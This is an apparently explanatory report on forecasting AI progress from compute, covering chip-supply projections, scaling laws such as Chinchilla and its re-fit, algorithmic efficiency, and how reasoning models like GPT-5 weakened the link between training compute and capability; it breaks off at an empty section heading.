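Forecasts of chip supply can be checked even when developers publish nothing about their models. Chip designers do not consistently disclose exact sales, but Epoch AI's open database, *AI Chip Sales*, estimates them from company earnings, analysts' figures and media reports. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over much of AI research within a few years. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the scenario's hardware projections, and its section on chip production does not depend on the rest of the scenario. Dean expected chips to become 1.35× more efficient each year and the total chip area produced to grow 1.65×, so the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about 2.25× a year. He projected a stock of 18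 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Dean's figure was about 10% lower. Most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales have a 90% interval of about 1.5× in either direction, so a 10% gap is too small to show that he was wrong. Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million were running by then, because chips take time to install. Sales are the better comparison because Dean counted chips produced.

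The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported an earlier count, published on 8 January, of more than 15 million. That count probably left out the last quarter of 2025, because Epoch AI's later work puts sales at about 16 million by the end of September that year. Dean's year-end projection would therefore have looked too high when compared with the January count.

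If Epoch AI is right, Dean came close partly because he started too high and expected too little growth, and the two errors offset each other. He put the stock at 8.5 million at the end of 2024, which means he expected it to roughly double in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled, which implies a starting point below 7 million. Dean's later figures may therefore prove too low. Epoch AI's guess of two- to threefold growth in 2026 would bring the stock to 40–60 million by the end of the year, and Dean's projection is at the bottom of that range.

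Dean also underestimated how fast the leading developer's compute would grow. He projected 3.4× a year through 2027, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million in 2025 alone.

Dean was more accurate about what would limit production. He named advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips need. He did not expect a shortage of the processors themselves. A 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the same two bottlenecks for 2025.

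### The limits ahead

Longer training runs account for a third of past growth in training compute and will probably be the first source of that growth to end. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown 1.4× a year since 2020, slower than for all large models since 2018. If that trend continues, training time would reach its economic limit, about nine months, in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

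The limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date. A run of length L has to start that long before the date, with the chips and methods available then. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous yearly rate g, the value of the run is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that performance per dollar improves 1.35× a year and that algorithmic efficiency triples, meaning that developers need a third as much compute each year for the same performance. Then g is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, about 8.6 months. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten it further, and Epoch AI's range for that progress is wide, from 2× to 6× a year.

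Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 5× a year to about 3.6× unless developers add chips faster. The leading companies have so far done this by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five.

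After that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, starting from what may be $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

There is only weak evidence that growth in chip supply is still slowing after the surge of 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign of a slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Dean expected limited factory capacity for the processors to cut yearly growth in chip output from 1.65× to about 1.25× after 2027. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also expects slower growth to 2030 than the AI Futures Project projected, mainly because of a bottleneck in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips.

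A given supply of power supports more computing over time, because newer chips use less of it for the same work. Dean projected that a data centre would need 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027, down from 1,300 in 2023. But demand for power is still rising quickly. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. The AI Futures Project originally projected 435 gigawatts worldwide in 2030, about a third of the generating capacity that Dean expected the United States to have in 2027.

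A lack of financing has not yet stopped any developer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's construction plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, although the largest developers now plan projects that cost far more than they earn. Their suppliers have less spare cash than before. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital expenditure at five large cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow before the end of the year.

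Human-written text is limited in a different way, because developers can't order more of it. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public stock is about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. If the largest datasets keep doubling every year from Trinity Large's 17 trillion tokens, they will reach that size in early 2030. Developers can still increase training compute after that by repeating text, generating synthetic data or relying more on reinforcement learning. Compute could therefore keep growing at the same rate while each additional operation improved the model less, and a chart of compute would not show this decline.

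### Why projections to 2030 differ

Projections of training compute in 2030 vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects a 125-fold increase, while a 2025 report from Epoch AI projects a 1,000-fold one. Such multiples are hard to compare unless they start from the same year. At 5× a year, training compute grows eightfold in less than 16 months, so starting points little more than a year apart could explain the entire eightfold gap.

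If both increases run from 2025 to 2030, the first amounts to growth of 2.6× a year and the second to 4×. The lower rate is close to the current growth in chip sales, and would be consistent with the largest runs no longer taking a rising share of the chips. The higher rate is at the bottom of Epoch AI's historical range, and would require that share to keep rising or chip production to speed up.

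Data-centre plans give some idea of what it would take to train a model with 125 or 1,000 times the compute of Grok 4. Meta's Hyperion campus is the largest in Epoch AI's list of planned sites. If Meta used all 3.7 million of its planned H100-equivalents for a single 8.6-month run, with each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% utilisation, the run would total about 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 67 times Grok 4. A 125-fold increase would need about twice Hyperion's computing power, and a 1,000-fold increase about 15 times. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach 15 times Hyperion's computing power in spring 2030, and a run of the same length could finish by the end of that year only if construction stays on schedule. Developers could reach that computing power sooner by spreading one run across several sites.

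## How well does training compute predict how capable a model will be?

Researchers have established that more training compute makes a language model better at predicting text, and roughly by how much. Forecasters usually want to know how much better the model will be at useful tasks, such as writing programs or answering science questions. Performance on these tasks tends to improve along with text prediction, but not at a fixed rate, and the developer's methods affect both.

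### The first scaling laws

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that if developers divide their compute well between model size and data, loss follows a power law:

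loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

A tenfold rise in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, whether the starting model is tiny or large. This relationship held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. Compute appealed to forecasters because they could estimate the loss from how much compute a developer had used, even if they knew little about the model's design.

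A developer can use extra compute to train a larger model or to train on more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it for a larger model, with about 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens for each tenfold increase in compute. Other developers followed this approach. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

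### The Chinchilla formula

The advice from Kaplan's team turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for shrinking the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) regardless of a run's length, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. Most of the team's models were also much smaller than those in the 2022 study.

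To test their finding, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. A forecaster who looked only at compute would have expected the two models to score the same.

Their formula for the loss treats size and data separately:

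L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

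Suppose a developer has ten times Chinchilla's compute. Compute is proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D), so increasing both by the same factor means multiplying each by the square root of ten, about 3.16. That gives a model with 221 billion parameters trained on 4.4 trillion tokens. The table shows the loss predicted using the published constants and using a later set.

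| Model | Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | published in 2022 | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times the compute | published in 2022 | 1.690 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| Chinchilla | re-fitted in 2024 | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the compute | re-fitted in 2024 | 1.817 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |

With the published constants, a tenfold rise in training compute lowers the loss by 0.07, or about 4%. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. The part of the loss above E falls by 29%. Another tenfold rise would cut that part by about the same percentage, but because less of it remains, the loss would fall by only 0.05.

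Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated the later constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original results from the position and colour of the dots in one of the original paper's charts, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The program that Hoffmann's team used to fit the constants had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also distorted the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The published constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the re-fitted ones imply about 20, which is the ratio used for Chinchilla itself.

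The re-fit supports the advice to grow models and datasets together. More importantly for forecasters, it lowers the estimated gain from extra compute by about a quarter, from 0.07 to 0.05. The new constants are still uncertain, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimate B at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

### Extrapolating the loss

A forecaster needs the formula to work for models larger than any used to fit it. *Skaling* (2026) tested this by comparing the Chinchilla formula with a rival. On one set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula had an R² of 0.995, meaning it accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the results, yet its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The rival formula roughly halved the error inside the range but was hardly better far outside it. A nearly perfect fit to past models is therefore weak evidence of which formula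 will predict the next ones.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew between the models used to fit it and the models it was used to predict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different training conditions can produce different slopes.

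Compute also predicts loss less well when developers choose not to minimise loss. Training with 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model costs less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore train some small models on far more data than the 20-to-1 ratio requires. If a developer used Chinchilla's compute to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, its loss would be 2.03 instead of 1.97, according to the re-fitted constants. A developer who kept to the 20-to-1 ratio could reach the same 2.03 with less than a fifth of the compute.

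### Why a predicted loss is not a predicted skill

Loss is an average over every token, including the endings of common phrases that almost any model gets right. A useful task may depend on a few difficult tokens, and often on getting all of them right. If a calculation has 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it correctly 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Steady improvement in prediction can therefore produce a steep rise in the task score, which is one reason some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

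Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a small model gets a question right by giving the right answer a probability of 30% and each of the three wrong ones no more than 25%. A larger model gives the right answer 35%, which lowers its loss on that answer, but it still gets the question wrong because it gives one of the wrong answers 40%. To predict the score, a forecaster would need to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change too.

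Chinchilla and Gopher show that loss and skill can be only loosely connected. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every category of the Pile, a large test collection, and scored higher in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. But it scored lower in four, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and econometrics (39% against 43%), though chance may explain some of those reversals. The re-fitted formula gives losses of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, and nobody could have predicted from that 0.03 difference that the average MMLU score would rise by 7.6 percentage points. Chinchilla's developers also made other small changes, such as using a better optimiser, so the loss formula may not capture the whole difference between the models.

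### OpenAI's advance predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known test of whether developers can predict skill directly. OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methods as GPT-4 and extrapolated from them.

OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the formula L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is compute and a, b and c are constants, to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the main run started and used no partial results from that run. GPT-4's final loss closely matched the prediction.

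OpenAI then tried to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a benchmark that asks for short Python functions. The pass rate for a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that the pass rates approximately followed this formula:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants, and this α is unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla formula. The negative logarithm is 0.69 for a problem the model solves in half its attempts and 2.3 for one it solves in a tenth of them. Under the formula, the average negative logarithm shrinks by the same factor each time compute rises tenfold.

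OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one it plotted, was very accurate. By OpenAI's account, the predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI published no error figures, so outsiders cannot say how many percentage points off the predictions were.

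This was a real prediction over a very large gap, since a thousandfold rise in training compute takes more than four years at fivefold growth a year. But OpenAI was predicting across model sizes with its methods nearly constant, whereas someone forecasting four years ahead has to allow for new methods. OpenAI also had a series of small models that nobody outside the company could study.

OpenAI restricted the analysis to problems that every model in the series could solve at least once given enough attempts, because very low pass rates are hard to measure. The method can therefore predict how quickly an existing ability will improve, but not whether a larger model will solve a problem that all the small models fail. OpenAI also described a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models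 would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

A later paper, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), adapted OpenAI's formula and fitted it to benchmark pass rates, including on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Using parameters and tokens separately gave a closer fit than using compute alone. The number of attempts allowed per problem also changed how predictable the pass rates were, so a benchmark's predictability depends partly on how testers score it.

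### Predictions from other people's models

Outsiders usually have to pool models from many developers, as David Owen of Epoch AI did in a 2024 study. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes Owen's study as using publicly available models from different families to relate compute to benchmark scores, even though some families get more from their compute than others.

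Such studies often fit an S-shaped curve. Scores stay near the level of guessing while the models are too weak for the benchmark, rise steeply, and then flatten as they approach 100%. Forecasts are least reliable at the lower end, because a score near the level of guessing doesn't show how much more compute the models need. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites Owen's study and another to conclude that performance usually improves predictably once models show the first signs of an ability.

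The same publication reports an R² of 0.45 between training compute and scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of PhD-level science questions. Differences in compute account statistically for a little under half the variation in scores among the models compared. Predicting a model's score from its compute would produce errors only about a quarter smaller than guessing the average score every time.

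That is too weak to predict a single model's capability with confidence, but it can indicate the general direction. Epoch AI found that GPQA scores had recently risen by about 14% for each tenfold increase in compute, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was broadly on that trend.

Compute does much better inside a single family, meaning a set of models that one developer trained by the same recipe at different sizes. Ruan and colleagues collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families. They used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, close to a general average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. Within a family, they found that

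capability ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν

with an R² above 0.9. Here θ is how much the family gains from extra compute, and ν sets its starting level. Both differ between families.

The contrast between 0.9 and 0.45 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the figures use different measures of capability and many families contain only three to five models, which a line can easily fit well. Still, it makes sense that compute should be a better guide when the recipe stays the same. Forecasting is harder because next year's model may belong to a new family whose θ and ν nobody has measured.

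Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's performance on complex agentic tasks, using relationships fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. They based the prediction on GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks because OpenAI had not disclosed the model's training compute. Their method can therefore let a tester skip an expensive evaluation, but it requires scores from a finished model.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

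Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute, and effective compute takes this gain in algorithmic efficiency into account:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP that uses methods three times as efficient as the base year's counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This adjustment would put old and new models on one scale if analysts knew how fast efficiency was improving.

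Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this rate with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, although on a different scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b represents the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, which gave an average of 0.168. They then calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

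Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small change in k has a large effect on the answer, as the estimates from the separate families show.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

The whole range therefore runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measured progress in time horizons instead of benchmark scores and estimated a gain of 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval that was also wide, from about 1.9× to 37×.

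These ranges make effective compute a poor basis for precise forecasts. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 17.5-fold a year with Whitfill's central estimate and 30-fold with Ho's. After three years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of five, even though both assume the same amount of training compute.

Effective compute can also seem to explain more than it does. Ho and colleagues calculated the gain in efficiency by subtracting compute's contribution from the measured rise in capability and attributing the rest to algorithms. If an analyst then multiplies compute by that gain and plots the result against the same capability scores, the two will match closely because the gain was calculated from those scores. To test the relationship fairly, the analyst would have to fix the rate of efficiency gain in advance and apply it to later models.

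A single multiplier may be the wrong description, because a new method may save more compute in large runs than in small ones. In that case, k changes and the gain depends on the size of the model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but had too little data to test it.

### Compute, algorithms and time

Training compute and algorithmic efficiency have risen together, and Ho's central figures show how this can mislead a forecaster. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln(4.5), or about 0.25 units of capability a year, while better methods add 0.30. The total, 0.55, is the rate Ho's team measured for the leading models.

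An analyst who plotted capability against the logarithm of compute alone would find a straight line with an excellent fit, but would attribute the whole 0.55 units a year to compute, more than twice its real contribution. The error would not show up while compute and methods both kept improving at the same pace, but it would if compute growth slowed. If that growth fell by half in logarithmic terms, from 4.5× to 2.1× a year, the compute-only line would predict a rise of 0.28 units a year. The actual rise would be 0.42 if methods kept improving at the same pace.

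Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would raise capability by between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year if compute stayed constant. Compute could therefore account for about a tenth to about four fifths of the total yearly gain.

Comparisons are more informative when only one factor changes. Models in one family use the same methods but different amounts of compute, so Ho's team used them to estimate k. Chinchilla and Gopher used nearly equal compute and differed mainly in how their developers divided it between model size and training data. Few such comparisons exist at the scale of the leading models because companies rarely publish a full family at that size.

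Epoch AI defends forecasting from compute by arguing that the most important new methods are those that let developers make good use of more compute, and that there is some evidence researchers need compute to find them. If so, compute partly causes algorithmic progress, and a trend line that attributes the gains from both to compute would still give good forecasts if compute growth slowed. Epoch AI calls this a key uncertainty, because capabilities could improve faster than it expects if compute is not the bottleneck.

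### A forecast for a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues built a mathematical model of this view to estimate how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and that algorithms improve in response to the compute developers use for experiments. They also assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute. They infer from the 2019–2025 record that total research compute and the time horizon each grew at a steady rate.

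From these assumptions they derive that the two growth rates are proportional:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon also halves, because developers have less compute for training and discover better methods more slowly.

The model's OpenAI scenario uses the company's own projections of its computing costs up to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. In this scenario, compute grows at about its old pace until around 2028 and then slows. An AI model with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month arrives in 2033, whereas simple extrapolation gives 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone arrives seven years later than extrapolation suggests. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after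 the slowdown begins.

Whitfill and colleagues checked their model against Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. If it is right, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. Fitting a single slope to 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906. The trend levelled off at the top, perhaps because Meta used the same training data for all sizes of Llama 3.1. When they used the Chinchilla formula to adjust for this, R² rose to 0.949. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and measured the Llama ones directly but less carefully than METR usually does.

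Some levelling off remained even then. If it is real, each further increase in compute extends the horizon by less, so a slowdown causes a longer delay. Allowing for this increased the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven, a large change that comes from a slight bend in a line fitted to two families.

The family comparison supports only part of the model. It shows what happens when compute changes and methods stay the same, but the long delays also depend on methods improving more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues get that slowdown by assuming that experimental compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a future in which AI systems improve algorithms rapidly without more hardware. They also calculated a version that includes human researchers, in which halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45%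 instead of 50%. That version assumes that staff numbers keep growing at their past rate, so it doesn't cover a sudden increase in research done by AI.

Some evidence also weighs against strict proportionality. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at 0.69 units a year instead of 0.35. They also note that METR had found that the time horizon's doubling time may have shortened in 2024, from seven months to four. Whitfill assumes that research compute grew steadily throughout, so the resulting model cannot produce such an acceleration. The evidence for an acceleration is not conclusive, because Ho's detection method also found accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. But if the acceleration is real, something other than the amount of research compute changed the rate of progress, and the most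 obvious candidate is the spread of reasoning models soon afterwards.

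## Did the signal weaken when gains moved to reasoning and inference?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

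A forecaster who relied on the old link between compute and ECI scores would have badly underestimated progress. At 5× a year, compute rises tenfold in about 17 months, so a tenfold rise went with about 9 ECI points at the old rate of progress and about 20 at the new one. Extending the trend for non-reasoning models to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which took the record that month, scored 162.5. The error of nearly 19 points is almost as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

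### When the acceleration began

The two rates probably overstate the change in September 2024. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and averages two very different years. The best score hardly moved between GPT-4 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus (126.5), released almost a year later. Over the next 12 months, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the first year may not have been quite so flat. But progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up too, which fits an earlier analysis where Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview.

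Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted later data. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, two separate straight lines predicted later data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so it is unclear whether there was a sudden break.

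The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. Epoch AI also points out that developers increased reinforcement learning, used more compute on each answer and had models write out their reasoning within the same few months. Nobody can tell from these trends how much each change contributed.

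### What GPT-4.5's extra compute bought

GPT-4.5 is the best available example of a large increase in compute without reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that comes to between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 6 to 27 times GPT-4's estimated compute. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters because no single one was big enough. Epoch AI's estimate relies mainly on one Microsoft site in Arizona, so it may be too low if some of the clusters were elsewhere.

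OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes a model with broader knowledge and a more natural manner, which the company expected to hallucinate less (present fewer false statements as fact). Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reports a very large improvement on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, but adds that casual users would find such gains hard to notice. But the price difference was large. Fortune (2025) put the model's price at 15 to 30 times that of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time.

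GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, about two points above the non-reasoning line. This is weak evidence that it was on trend, because GPT-4.5 was one of the ten models Epoch AI used to set the line. The blogger tmychow made a more independent check in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, using eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, which Meta released within eight months of each other. Their scores show roughly how much extra compute raises performance when methods barely change. By that standard, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as would be expected from a tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI likewise found that GPT-4.5 was broadly on the GPQA trend.

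GPT-4.5 should have easily beaten a trend line based only on compute, however, because OpenAI also had two years to improve its methods. Buyers were also comparing it with competing models rather than a trend line. OpenAI's own o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.8. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-4.5 as widely seen as disappointing. It quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than an older and smaller Anthropic model. Fortune reported that OpenAI at first wrote in the accompanying paper that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, then deleted the statement within hours.

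Comparing GPT-4.5 with o1 shows why training compute had become a poorer guide to AI progress. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and estimates that the reasoning training added between 1% and 30% to the original model's compute. o1 scored almost 14 points above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5, which used roughly ten times GPT-4o's compute, scored less than 9 points above it.

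### Why GPT-5 used less compute and did better

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It scored 150 on the ECI, about 12 points above GPT-4.5, though OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Epoch AI (2025) attributes this to the low cost of the new post-training methods.

Until then, developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. If a model used 100 units for pretraining and one for post-training, tripling pretraining would add 200 units, while tripling post-training would add two. Epoch AI argues that, with the new methods, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. Developers could therefore make large gains while total training compute rose by only 2%, too little to notice on a chart that covers several orders of magnitude.

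The same methods let a developer reach a given level of performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's example, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million. Both the tenfold saving and the dollar amounts are rough. Epoch AI estimated the saving from limited data and says it varies by benchmark. Its own figures for GPT-4.5's chips and rental prices imply a cost nearer $400 million.

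OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5 instead, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long. A larger model needs more time and compute per practice attempt, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more high-quality training problems. It was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models had been better at coding. A smaller model is cheaper to run as well, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

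OpenAI was also short of chips. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and continuing that pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. Such a run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, You told Transformer, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, while the same increase every three years requires about fivefold annual growth.

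GPT-5 improved on GPT-4's time horizon by a factor of 25, compared with a factor of 36 for GPT-4 over GPT-3, according to Epoch AI. Some commentators still thought GPT-5 showed a slowdown. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* examines a New Scientist article by Alex Wilkins, who wrote that on many benchmarks GPT-5 had gained less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks he meant, his examples included MMLU, on which GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 scored only a few points more. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's 42-point gain, whereas the time horizon has no upper limit.

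The trend in training compute could continue at 5× a year because it tracks the largest models, which were no longer the best. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5× a year would have multiplied it by 56. Grok 4 was the largest known training run, but its ECI score of 146.9 was no higher than that of OpenAI's o3 from three months earlier.

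Post-training cannot stay this cheap. The table shows how much tripling it adds to the total as its share grows.

| Post-training compute before tripling, relative to pretraining | Rise in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% |

Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected that such growth could not last much more than another year, and that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

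OpenAI does not publish the compute of its leading models, so outsiders cannot check the forecast about GPT-6, though they can check its score. Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 166 on the ECI in September 2026. Epoch AI's reasoning trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gave about 165 for that month. For this short forecast, extending the trend over time worked well without any data on compute.

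### Compute that the final-run figure leaves out

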